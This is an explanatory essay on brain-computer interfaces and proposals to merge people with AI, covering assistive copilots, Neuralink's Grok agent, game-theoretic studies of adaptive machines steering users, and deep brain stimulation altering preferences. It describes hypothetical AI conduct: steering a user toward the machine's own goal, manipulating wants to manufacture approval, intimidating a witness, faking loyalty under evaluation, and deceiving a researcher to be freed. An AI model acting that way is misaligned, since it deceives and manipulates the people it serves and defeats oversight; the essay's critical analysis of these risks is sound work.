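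The cursor's paths became straighter with the copilot, which is evidence against this explanation. A machine guessing at random would head for the right target only one time in eight. The copilot's only information about the target came from the person's decoded movements, so the person must have been choosing the target. A run without a person would still help to show how little signal the copilot needed from the person to do the rest.

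The evidence also comes from very few people. The researchers tested two other paralysed people for a day each but did not continue with them, because the cap did not pick up clear enough signals when they tried to move their legs. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández pointed out that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not imitate daily life.

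### Whose words come out

Speech implants also depend on expectations about language. In a common design, a decoder estimates which sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model, trained on which words tend to follow one another, helps choose the sentence. The software multiplies how well each sentence fits the signal by how likely the language model rates it. Suppose a patient tries to say "I hate the soup". The signal favours "hate" over "ate" by three to one, but the language model rates "I ate the soup" as ten times more likely. The combined score favours "ate" by ten to three, so the software chooses "I ate the soup".

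Such errors should be rare with an implant as accurate as the one from UC Davis. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* explains that devices of this type read single neurons or small groups of them. When the signal is clear, the output depends less on the language model. But the remaining errors will tend to be plausible sentences, which listeners are unlikely to question.

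Some Neuralink users let an AI suggest words as well as decode their brain signals. Kenneth Shock, who has the nerve disease ALS, chose his own words when he told his partner "I love you" through his implant, thinking the phrase and then confirming it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026). Bradford Smith, who also has ALS and cannot speak, has used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on social media. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* relays a concern from *MIT Technology Review* that this makes it hard to tell what Smith means to say from what Grok suggests. TechRound reports that Neuralink's engineers have also tried a chat window that listens to the room and offers quick replies, and Smith picks one with a thought.

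When Smith chooses one of four suggested replies, he conveys two bits of information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, so a 60-letter reply contains roughly 60 bits, nearly all of them supplied by the machine. The reply can still be true to what Smith thinks, just as a birthday card can be sincere when somebody else wrote the verse. But unless he is willing to type, he can only choose from the replies the machine offers.

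In October 2026 Neuralink went from having AI suggest words to having it carry out tasks. The Chinese news report *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Shock imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent took over his computer and opened YouTube. The report contrasts this with moving a cursor, where one task may take dozens of small movements and the user has to watch them all. With the agent, the user supplies a single intention and the AI works out the steps. The implant needs no extra electrodes for this because the AI makes the additional decisions.

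### When help becomes substitution

Defenders of this kind of help have a strong reply to the worry that the machine is taking over. With *α* set to zero, noise in the paralysed man's signals controlled the robot arm, and he failed all 32 attempts. With the copilot, the arm did more of what he wanted. Fernández likewise thinks that the AI improves a user's experience without taking control away. People also delegate without surrendering their will, as when a passenger gives a taxi driver an address and leaves the turns to the driver.

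So who is in charge depends less on the machine's share of the work than on whether the result still follows the person's aim when the machine had not predicted it. If the man wants the right-hand target instead of the left, the cursor should go right, and with Lee and colleagues' copilot it evidently did. But the researchers chose every target from the copilot's list, so they did not test what happened when a user wanted to go somewhere else.

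Smith's case is harder to judge. If the window offered only polite replies and he wanted to be rude, he could type his own, but the window exists because typing used to mean pauses of several minutes. When typing is that slow, a person may settle for a suggested reply that is close enough. With the Grok agent, the user states the goal and the AI picks the means, which is the same problem as with the AI that would intimidate a witness to win a lawsuit. Confirming the request beforehand would not help, because the request doesn't specify the means.

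Farhadi and colleagues recommend that the human remain the leader, setting objectives, making strategic decisions and stepping in when the machine goes wrong. They also observe that accurate assistance can feel like an extension of the user's own will. That feeling is little evidence that the machine serves the user's goals, especially in a merge, because Musk's tertiary layer would presumably feel like the user's own thinking even if it served other goals.

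The leader also has to be able to recognise a mistake. In the copilot study, anyone could see whether the cursor had reached the target. If a merged person's AI overrode a decision, the person would have to work out whether the AI had found a better way to the same goal or was pursuing a different one. This would be harder the further the AI's abilities exceeded the person's. The students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study had trouble with a much easier case, in which a robot reached for one of two objects on a table. Once they had seen the robot go wrong, they stopped trusting its aggressive mode, and they could not tell from its movements whether it was right.

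## How an adaptive machine can steer the person coupled to it

A blending formula sets how much weight the machine's choice gets, but it leaves out learning. People adjust to an interface as they use it, and many interfaces adjust to their users at the same time. The two then form a coupled system, each continually responding to the other's signals. If their goals differ, the machine may be able to steer the person, which means achieving its own goal by influencing what the person finds it best to do. Steering doesn't require the power to overrule the person or stimulate their brain. A merged person could therefore have the final say over every action and still bring about the outcome the machine aims for.

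### A game between two learners

*A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* treats the brain and its decoder as two agents and simulates them adapting to each other. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can predict what behavior two such learners will settle into. It gives each learner a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of their actions. Each learner adjusts its actions to make its own number as small as possible.

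Suppose Ana controls the window in a shared office and Ben controls the radiator. She wants fresh air, and he wants to be warm. They are at a Nash equilibrium if neither would gain by changing their own setting while the other's stayed the same. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one of them leads. If Ana leads, she knows how Ben will adjust the radiator for each position of the window, and she picks the position that suits her best once he has adjusted. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the other person. If Ben leads, he might commit to turning the radiator down two notches for every centimetre Ana opens the window. She can still open it as far as she likes, but he has picked the rule so that the opening she finds best is the one he wanted.

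Now let a person choose an action *h* and a machine an action *m*, with costs *c*ₕ(*h*, *m*) and *c*ₘ(*h*, *m*). "Arg min" means the choice that makes a cost smallest. At a Nash equilibrium (*h*₀, *m*₀), each action is the best reply to the other:

*h*₀ = arg min over *h* of *c*ₕ(*h*, *m*₀), and *m*₀ = arg min over *m* of *c*ₘ(*h*₀, *m*)

If the person leads in a Stackelberg game, and *b*(*h*) is the machine's best reply to *h*, then

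*h*₀ = arg min over *h* of *c*ₕ(*h*, *b*(*h*)), and *m*₀ = *b*(*h*₀)

If the machine leads in a reverse Stackelberg game, it chooses a rule π that turns each *h* into an *m*. The person's best reply to the rule is *r*(π) = arg min over *h* of *c*ₕ(*h*, π(*h*)), and the machine chooses

π₀ = arg min over π of *c*ₘ(*r*(π), π(*r*(π)))

### Three ways for a machine to learn

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether real people end up at these points. They recruited 60 people online, 20 for each of three experiments. Participants set *h* by moving a cursor between −1, at the left edge of a browser window, and +1, at the right. The screen showed a bar whose height rose with the participant's cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. Participants could not see the machine's action.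 The machine knew its own cost function and observed the cursor. The costs were the same in all three experiments:

*c*ₕ = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

*c*ₘ = ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*²

The person's cost reaches its minimum of zero when *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's reaches its minimum, also zero, when both are 0. Only the machine's learning method changed between experiments.

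The machine in the first experiment used gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers its cost. With these costs, each step changes *m* to *m* + *η*(*h* − *m*), where *η* is the learning rate. When *η* = 0, the machine stays at −0.2, where the researchers set it. The person's best reply is also −0.2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. When *η* = 1, the machine copies the cursor sixty times a second, so *m* = *h* and the person's cost becomes 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096. This is lowest at *h* = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

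Participants' actions matched both predictions, shifting from one to the other as the machine's learning rate rose through seven values. Participants did better with the fast machine because it reacted almost at once. The bar therefore showed them the result of each movement after the machine had responded, so they could find the best position by trial and error without knowing that they were leading the machine. The case with no learning is a weaker test because the researchers had already set the machine to its equilibrium value, and only the person had to find theirs.

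In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule of the form *m* = *Lh* for one 20-second trial and added a constant to the rule for the next. It compared the two trials to estimate how far the person moved in response to a given move of its own, then adopted the rule that would be best if this estimate stayed true. But people changed their reactions once the rule changed, so the machine had to estimate again. Over ten rounds, play moved towards a point where each side is right about how the other reacts, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. People's reactions ended up as predicted, although their average positions stopped a little short of the prediction. The shift helped the person and hurt the machine, which had treated the person's reactions as fixed even though its own rule was producing them.

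The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person. It ran one trial with the rule *m* = *Lh* and another with a slightly different *L*, compared its costs, and moved *L* in the direction that lowered them. This is policy-gradient learning, in which a machine searches for a better rule, or "policy", instead of a better action. *L* began at 1, the copying rule, and the theory predicted that it would settle at 5/11, or about 0.45.

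Substituting *m* = *Lh* into the person's cost shows why. The terms in which *h* is not squared add up to (10 − 22*L*)*h*/75, and they vanish when *L* = 5/11. What remains is

*c*ₕ = 0.096 + 0.397*h*²

so the person's best choice is *h* = 0, which puts the machine at *m* = 0, its own ideal. If the machine simply stayed at 0, the person could lower their cost to 0.087 by moving to −0.133. Under the rule, the same move drags the machine to −0.061 and raises the person's cost to 0.103. Participants who tried it would see the bar grow and go back.

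By the last round, the average positions and the machine's average cost did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, though *L* had not quite come down to 5/11. This took less than seven minutes of play. Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when the machine started from a different rule, when they tried nine different ideal points for it, and when they used cost functions of another shape.

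The cost functions give these values at each predicted outcome:

| What the machine does | Predicted outcome (*h*, *m*) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | Nash (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the cursor | Stackelberg, person leading (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Replies to the person's estimated reactions | Consistent conjectural variations (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
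| Learns which rule lowers its own cost | Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

The person's cost was 20% higher when the machine steered them than when they led, but still a third lower than with a machine that never moved. In all three experiments, people came close to the best available reply to whatever the machine was doing. In a survey covering these experiments and the versions with other cost functions, the typical participant rated their own performance much nearer to "perfect" than to "failure", which was accurate given the choices the machine had left them.

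### Where the machine's hold comes from

To steer a person to a particular point, the machine needs a straight-line rule that passes through it with the slope

*L* = −(∂*c*ₕ/∂*h*) / (∂*c*ₕ/∂*m*)

The two derivatives measure how fast the person's cost changes at that point as their own action changes and as the machine's action changes. At *h* = *m* = 0 they are 2/15 and −22/75, so the slope is 5/11. With this slope, the machine's reaction cancels any gain the person would get from moving slightly.

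If the person's cost did not depend on *m*, the denominator would be zero and no slope would work. The machine's influence over a person therefore comes from how much the person's results depend on what the machine does. Advocates of merging want that dependence to be very large, because the AI component would do much of its user's remembering and planning. The component could give excellent help with projects that suited its goal and mediocre help with the rest. The user would then sensibly spend more time on the projects that were going well.

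The steering machine gained this influence over the person, and a better outcome for itself, by learning which reactions improved that outcome. Speed does not explain the difference, because the copying machine reacted just as fast and left the person in the lead.

### An interface that reads muscles

The bar game used a mouse or a touchscreen. *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) applied game theory to a device that reads muscle signals. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) gives a fuller account of the experiment. Fourteen people with no known motor disorders wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscles to keep a cursor on a wandering target. Each completed 16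 five-minute trials. The decoder began every trial with random settings, so people might have no control of the cursor at first, and it updated itself about every 20 seconds.

For each update, the software used the latest stretch of data to find the decoder that would minimise

(tracking error)² + *λ* × (size of the decoder)²

and then moved part of the way from the old decoder to that one. A "slow" decoder moved a quarter of the way and a "fast" one moved three quarters. The effort penalty, *λ*, was either 100 or 1,000.

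People's tracking improved more over a trial with the slow decoder than with the fast one. Their estimated way of turning what they saw into muscle activity also changed more with the slow decoder, which suggests that the fast decoder changed before they could learn to use it. In the bar game, the fastest machine was better for the person than the slowest, but it followed one simple rule that people could discover, while the fast decoder kept replacing its rule.

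Raising the effort penalty made the decoder's numbers smaller, so the same muscle activity moved the cursor less. Tracking improved by about as much as before, but users' estimated effort rose, meaning they responded to what they saw with stronger muscle signals. The cursor also moved more slowly. Between the two settings, some users mainly changed their effort, some mainly let the cursor's speed change, and others did both. A designer who checked only the tracking scores would have missed that the higher penalty had moved work from the machine to the user.

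*UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), a university news report, describes this game as cooperation, which is fair because the decoder and the user had the same objective of following the target. In the report, Samuel Burden, who worked on both studies, suggests that a rehabilitation device could draw out movements that are hard to teach by instruction. No decoder in the experiment worked against the user's task, so the experiment is better evidence that a machine's settings can shape behaviour than that a machine can exploit someone.

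### Whether the user had changed

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the experiment cannot separate what the user learned from what the user and the decoder did together. Researchers know the decoder's settings exactly, but they have to infer the user's. Madduri and colleagues took each 20-second stretch of data and used linear regression to find the matrix *Ê* that best converted the task information *x* (such as the target's position and the cursor's error) into the muscle signals *u*:

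*Ê* = arg min over *E* of Σ‖*u* − *Ex*‖²

They read changes in *Ê* as changes in the user.

Waggoner proves that different users can produce the same *Ê*. Suppose that one user always follows a fixed rule *E*₀, and that another follows *E*₀ + Δ, where Δ varies over time. If the second user's variations satisfy

Σ*ux*ᵀ = *E*₀ Σ*xx*ᵀ

over the stretch, the regression returns *E*₀ for both. For example, one person might respond to each centimetre of error with two units of muscle activity throughout. Another might respond with one unit for ten seconds and three units for the next ten. If the errors are similar in both halves, the regression gives two units for both people, although only one of them changed.

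The opposite mistake is possible too, because a changing decoder alters the situations the user faces. Suppose a woman responds with one unit of muscle activity per centimetre of error, up to a limit of five units. While the decoder is poor and her errors are about ten centimetres, she appears to respond with half a unit per centimetre. Once the decoder has improved and her errors are about four centimetres, she appears to respond with one unit per centimetre, so the estimate of her responsiveness doubles even though she has learned nothing.

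Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings changed how the joint system behaved. The experiment also contains evidence of learning that does not rely on *Ê*. People tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first, although the set of decoder conditions was the same and the decoder carried nothing over from earlier trials. The users must have improved in some way, but this does not show what they had learned or what they were trying to minimize. To find out, Waggoner suggests adding random disturbances to the decoder, which would show how a user reacts to changes that the loop did not cause. Longer experiments with fewer resets might also help.

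Anyone overseeing a merge would face the same difficulty. The machine in the bar game steered the person by tracking its own cost, without estimating the person's. An outsider would need a carefully designed experiment to tell whether a machine had changed its user.

### From a bar on a screen to a capable AI

The participants in the bar game were easy to steer because they could move only one thing, could not see what the machine was doing, and could not bargain with it or switch it off. The researchers also gave them their goal. A merged person could have second thoughts about a goal, and might notice that some plans always went badly for no clear reason.

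But noticing would not be enough. While the rule *m* = 5*h*/11 is in force, *h* = 0 is the best choice even for someone who knows the rule. A person who also knew that the machine was still learning could do better by accepting a taller bar for a few trials, so that the machine's costs rose whenever it lowered *L*. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could respond by reasoning at a still higher level, and that in theory this goes on forever. They did not observe this escalation, possibly because the people and the machines both had limited computing resources. If the AI were far more capable than its user, the user would probably be the first to reach a level they couldn't reason beyond.

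The experiments are a poor guide to how much an AI would steer a person in a real merge. The machine had only one number to learn, and the person's costs stayed the same. Outside the laboratory, people's moods and circumstances change from hour to hour, and this noise could hide the small differences in cost that policy-gradient learning depends on. A capable AI could get around the noise, because it would be with its user all day and could use general knowledge about people to predict which rules would work instead of relying on trial and error.

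### Choosing a machine that defers

Stopping the machine from learning makes it safe only if its rule is already a good one. The rule *m* = 5*h*/11 steers people just as well if it never changes again. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its model's assumptions, a decoder that adapts alongside its user cannot outperform the best fixed decoder, provided the user learns to operate it optimally, but someone still has to find that fixed decoder. A frozen AI component would also fall behind AI systems that kept improving, which merging was supposed to prevent.

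Chasnov and colleagues conclude that limiting a machine's algorithms may be necessary when its goals conflict with people's. Their results suggest that one possible limit is to let the machine adjust its actions but not experiment with its rules. The person would then keep the lead, as with the copying machine. This limit would be hard to enforce on an AI that plans, because planning includes working out how a user will respond to the different ways it could behave.

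A better reply from defenders of merging is that designers choose what the machine minimises. Chasnov and colleagues mention assistive devices whose designers choose a cost in deference to the user, such as the energy the user's body burns. In the bar game, a machine given the person's cost function would aim for *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7. Any straight-line rule through that point would work, because the person's cost is lowest there. That cost would be zero, compared with 0.080 when the person led a machine with other aims. Steering would then benefit people, since the machine would guide them to a result they could not reach alone.

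The reply works in the bar game because the researchers wrote the person's cost function, one line of algebra, and could copy it. Nobody has such a formula for a real person's whole life, so somebody has to find out what the user's costs are, and a signal that is easy to measure, like the smoker's craving, can be the wrong one. Policy-gradient learning does not help, because it steers people without estimating their costs. Even in Madduri's experiment, no single effort penalty would suit everyone, since some users would want an interface that spares their muscles and others would want one that exercises them. Choosing a cost function that makes the machine defer to the user, and making sure the machine actually minimizes it as it learns, are themselves alignment tasks.

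## What changes when a device can alter what a person wants

The machine in the bar game changed which action was best for people, but not the costs the researchers had assigned them. A device with write access might change what its user wants. The usual test of whether an AI serves someone is whether that person approves of what it does. If the AI component of a merged system can produce that approval itself, the approval no longer shows whose goals the system is following.

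### How approval stops working as a check

Suppose an AI component learns from how satisfied its user, Marta, feels at the end of each day. Marta wants to leave her office job and train as a nurse, which will be hard and make her miserable for a while. The component can stimulate the areas of her brain that process reward.

1. The device stimulates. While Marta thinks about her present job, the component slightly raises activity in her reward areas, perhaps as one of many small variations it tries.
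2. The want changes. Staying begins to appeal to her, and nursing seems less urgent.
3. Marta endorses the result. She decides to stay, feels content with the decision and can give reasons for it.
4. The device learns from the endorsement. It treats her contentment as evidence that the stimulation served her, so it does more of the same.

The component led to this outcome without a hostile goal, by keeping Marta satisfied as its makers asked it to. A veto would not protect her, because she no longer wants to use it.

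A little algebra shows when a device would take this route. Let *w* be what Marta wants and *x* what she gets, on the same scale, starting at *w*₀ and *x*₀. Her dissatisfaction is (*w* − *x*)². The device can close the gap from either end, at a cost *k*₁ for changing her circumstances and *k*₂ for changing her wants, so it minimises

(*w* − *x*)² + *k*₁(*x* − *x*₀)² + *k*₂(*w* − *w*₀)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

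(*w*₀ − *w*) / (*x* − *x*₀) = *k*₁ / *k*₂

If Marta's wants are nine times easier to change than her circumstances, nine tenths of the reduction in the gap between them comes from changing her wants. Without write access, *k*₂ is in effect very large, and the device has to improve her life. Her final rating depends only on the gap that remains, so nobody could tell from the rating whether her wants or her circumstances had changed.

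Engineers have already proposed most of the components of such a loop. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes an implant that reads from one part of the brain, stimulates another and trains itself on the results. In one example, a stroke patient cannot move a hand, and a neural network turns the patient's brain activity into stimulation. Nobody knows in advance which stimulation will produce the right movement, so a second network first learns to predict behaviour from stimulation. The software then measures how far the hand missed its target, traces the error back through the second network and adjusts the first.

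The target in this design is the place the patient is trying to reach. If a designer replaced that target with a satisfaction score, the same procedure would search for stimulation that makes people report satisfaction. Nobody had tested the full design in animals or people when Rao described it.

### Animals guided by reward

Simpler loops have changed how animals behave. Rao recounts an early experiment by José Delgado, whose device monitored a monkey's amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and stimulated an area associated with punishment each time it detected a particular burst of activity. After six days the bursts had fallen to 1% of their normal level, and the monkey had become quiet and withdrawn. Efforts to treat depression and other disorders in people this way gave inconsistent results.

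In the best-known demonstration, which used reward, Talwar, Xu, Hawley and their colleagues (2002) reported in *Rat navigation guided by remote control* that an experimenter could guide a distant rat much like a robot. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the five rats each carried a backpack of electronics. A pulse to the brain area that processes whisker signals felt like a touch on one side of the face. If the rat turned that way, the researchers stimulated its medial forebrain bundle, a reward pathway. Talwar said the rats learned this in five or ten minutes.

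The researchers steered the rats over concrete rubble, up a tree and across a brightly lit arena, which rats normally avoid. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reported a range of up to 500 metres. In *Rattractor*, Sudo, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023) later guided rats without a human operator. In their experiment with nine rats, a camera tracked each animal and triggered reward stimulation to keep it inside an area the researchers had chosen.

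Talwar's rats probably still disliked bright light, but the stimulation outweighed the dislike. Innovations-report noted that even continuous stimulation would not make a rat jump from a dangerous height, and Talwar said the animals "work with their instincts". The control is also hard to maintain. According to *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot*, training for steering commands takes one to two weeks, with refreshers every few days, and the angle of a turn is difficult to control precisely.

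### A new taste in music

Patients, unlike rats, can report whether they endorse what they are doing. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep inside the brain, and a device sends regular pulses through them, usually to treat Parkinson's disease.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a centre of the brain's reward system. Within six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score on the standard severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began calling himself "Mr. B. II", an improved version of himself.

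About half a year after the operation, Mr. B. happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He had never cared much about music, though for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years, without tiring of it. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites and ignored Cash, apparently without noticing the change.

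The doctors decided this was not a new obsession, because he felt no anxiety before listening and no distress if he could not listen. They also suggest that Cash's music may have suited his new confidence, in which case the stimulation changed his taste only indirectly. This is a single case without a blind test, but his returns to the Stones are good evidence that the stimulation mattered.

It is unclear which of Mr. B.'s preferences a device that learns from endorsement should follow. He would approve of the Cash records with the stimulation on, but choose the Stones with it off. The same problem can arise with more serious decisions, such as whether to continue treatment. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation left him in a lasting manic state that drugs could not control, and his doctors considered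 him mentally incompetent while the device was on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic in that state, but the paper objects that this is her interpretation, not his testimony.

### How common such changes are

Larger studies have found milder changes. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a partner or relative rated those characteristics before the operation and six and twelve months after it. Of the 49 patients who finished the study, 27 reported a substantial change in at least one characteristic. Of the 43 changes they reported, 38 were increases in the characteristic and five, in four patients, were decreases.

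The relatives' ratings matter most here because the relatives had not received stimulation themselves. They reported 42 substantial changes, 37 of them gains, and their scores tended to rise and fall with the patients'. So the patients were probably not just pleased with whatever the device had done to them. But the study measured characteristics such as humour, kindness and independence, which are only loosely related to what a person wants.

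Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, come closer to a change in what a person wants. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 studies with 582 patients. The share with such a disorder fell from 28% before surgery to 6% afterwards. New disorders appeared in 38 patients, mostly for a short time. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a prospective study of 217 patients in which 22 of 23 existing disorders had gone after a year and eight patients had developed new ones. *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders*, a review of 159 patients' records, found 17 new cases.

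Much of the improvement probably comes from lower doses of medication. Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's multiply the odds of impulsive or compulsive behaviour by 2 to 3.5, and stimulation lets doctors cut the dose. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites a year-long comparison with patients who had no surgery, in which lower doses explained most of the early benefit. These figures therefore do not show that stimulation often gives people new desires. The drugs are stronger evidence than stimulation that a physical intervention can make people want to gamble.

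Patients may also miss changes that other people see. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023) followed 48 patients for over a year. The clearest shifts in personality scores, towards apathy and poorer planning, came from relatives' questionnaires, though they fell just short of statistical significance. All the patients and caregivers called the declines tolerable given how much else had improved. Apathy may become more common over longer periods. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) cites a group in which it rose from 3% before surgery to 25% about six years later. Disease and reduced medication can both cause apathy, so stimulation may not be the cause.

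### Whether brains could resist

None of these stimulators was designed to change what anyone wanted. niplav argues that people would have little defence against an unaligned AI that tried to. Humans have always lived among others who tried to manipulate them through speech, and have presumably evolved some resistance to it. But nothing in their past interfered with individual neurons, so they didn't evolve resistance to that. An AI with write access to its user's brain might take over the user and have them start more copies of it on better computers.

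In niplav's view, restricting the device to a few areas would help less than one might expect, because the brain isn't modular. Parkinson's surgery supports this view. Surgeons target the part of the subthalamic nucleus involved in movement, but the whole structure is only a few millimetres wide, and Pomes and colleagues link stimulation of its inner, emotional part to episodes of elation and mania.

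Present stimulation is far too coarse to install a chosen goal. Mr. B.'s doctors used two electrodes with four contacts each and sent the same pulses 185 times a second. They could not have chosen to make him like Johnny Cash, and they learned of the change when he told them. An AI trying to keep Marta in her job would need to find and alter the neural activity connected with that job without changing anything else about her, which no current device can do.

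This is right about today's implants, but a device in a loop does not need to understand how the brain stores a goal in order to change it. Like the policy-gradient machine in the bar game, it can try variations and keep those that raise its score. A merge would also require much finer access to the brain than present implants have, so building one would remove the protection that their coarseness gives. The changes might also outlast the device. Rao expects repeated pairing of recorded activity with stimulation to strengthen connections between brain areas, enough that some patients could have the implant removed. That would be very good for a patient with a paralysed hand, but it would also mean that a person's old goals might not return when the current was switched off, as Mr. B.'s old taste did.

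Changing what a person wants can still help that person. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, distinguish stimulation that acts on desire, on self-control and on emotion, and argue that the differences matter for a patient's autonomy. A smoker trying to quit might gladly accept a device that weakened the craving. But the same device could instead weaken the wish to quit, which would relieve the smoker's inner conflict equally well.

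One safeguard, which Merner and colleagues used, is to ask people what they care about before the stimulation starts and later consult someone the device has not affected. This would catch some of the worst cases. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and we can't tell which changes were good from a list of goals made years ago. If nearly everyone merged, as Musk hopes, unaffected observers would also be hard to find.

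### A duty of loyalty

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, by Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), addresses devices that read the brain and act on it within milliseconds. They warn that a system optimized for speed or engagement might learn to nudge its user's moods or choices towards its own objectives. The user cannot check how the device interprets their signals, may not notice the nudge, and may explain the resulting choice as their own. Over months, the brain could adapt to the device and become more open to its influence.

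Their remedy comes from the law on doctors, lawyers and trustees, who hold power over people unable to monitor them. A brain device and its maker would owe the user three duties:

- Loyalty: never putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare, and disclosing conflicts.
- Care: competent design, testing and monitoring, with support for the user's own decisions.
- Confidentiality: sharing brain data only with informed consent.

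A separate "guardian" model would check each action the main system proposed and block any that broke these duties. For instance, it would stop a robotic arm from moving in response to brain activity that precedes a conscious intention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also call for outside review boards and offer sample wording for a statute.

The legal half of the proposal could do real good because, whatever the AI's goals, it would forbid a company from selling influence over its customers. The technical half depends on alignment, and the paper itself calls the design "fundamentally an AI alignment problem". The paper also concedes that a guardian trained on human feedback may learn to look loyal during evaluation while pursuing other goals.

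One of its checks would look for misalignment by comparing what the system had decoded from the user's brain with what the user then consciously did. This check would not catch a device that could change the user's intentions, because the user would then do what the device had predicted.

### What a read-only link gives up

A simpler answer for defenders of merging is to leave out write access. niplav agrees that a device that only records could not take over its user in this way, though it would let an AI learn about human psychology faster. The AI could still steer a user without stimulation, as in the bar game, or manipulate them through what it showed them. niplav imagines an AI that alters its own network so that a researcher inspecting it sees signs of suffering and sets it free. But any AI with a screen could do these things.

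Ruling out stimulation would mean giving up much of what advocates promise. Rao's list of possible uses for two-way devices includes restoring memories, unlearning traumatic ones, improving emotional function and adding knowledge and skills, all of which require stimulation. So does artificial touch, which helped a paralysed patient control the grip of a robotic hand better than sight alone did. A designer could let the device write only to the senses, but that would rely on brain areas being separate enough, which niplav doubts.

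A read-only implant would also rule out Musk's tertiary layer. It would address his complaint that typing on a phone with two thumbs is slow, but the AI's answers would still reach the user through the eyes and ears. They would not feel like the user's own thoughts, and the user could treat them with the suspicion people have learned to apply to what others tell them.

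## Whether a neural link would show a person the AI's goals

Some advocates of a two-way link hope that a person would know the AI component's intentions as directly as they know their own. niplav quotes Urban's account of how he came to accept this idea. Urban had kept picturing an AI whose voice he could hear in his head but which still seemed like an outsider. While rereading Musk's remarks, he concluded, "The AI would be me. Fully." People know that they want lunch without having to investigate themselves. If the user knew the AI's aims in the same way, the businesswoman with the lawsuit would notice a plan to intimidate a witness as soon as the AI formed it, and she could drop it.

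This hope depends on three requirements:

- Capacity: the link has to carry enough information about the AI, and the person has to be able to take it in.
- Translation: something has to turn the AI's internal states into concepts the person understands, and do so faithfully.
- Readable goals: the AI's goals have to be represented somewhere inside it, in a form that a device can find.

A faster link would help only with capacity.

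### How much a person could take in

At any moment, the internal state of an AI model is a large set of numbers called activations. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized model with 64 layers. Each layer produces 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), so the model produces about 330,000 numbers per token, or roughly five million bits at 16 bits per number. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about ten bits per second, in tasks as different as typing and playing a video game. At that rate, a person would need about six days to take in the model's state for one token.

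The senses gather information millions of times faster than that, which suggests that much of the limit lies in the brain rather than in the slow thumb-typing Musk complains about. An advocate could reply that nobody needs all those numbers, just as nobody needs to know what each of a friend's neurons is doing to understand the friend. But then some system has to select what to leave out and translate the rest into a form the person can use, and a person who can take in less has to trust that translation more.

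At first, the AI would also be better at using the link to understand the person than the person would be at using it to understand the AI. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe what they want and why, and nobody has comparable experience of what goes on inside an AI.

### The diamond in the vault

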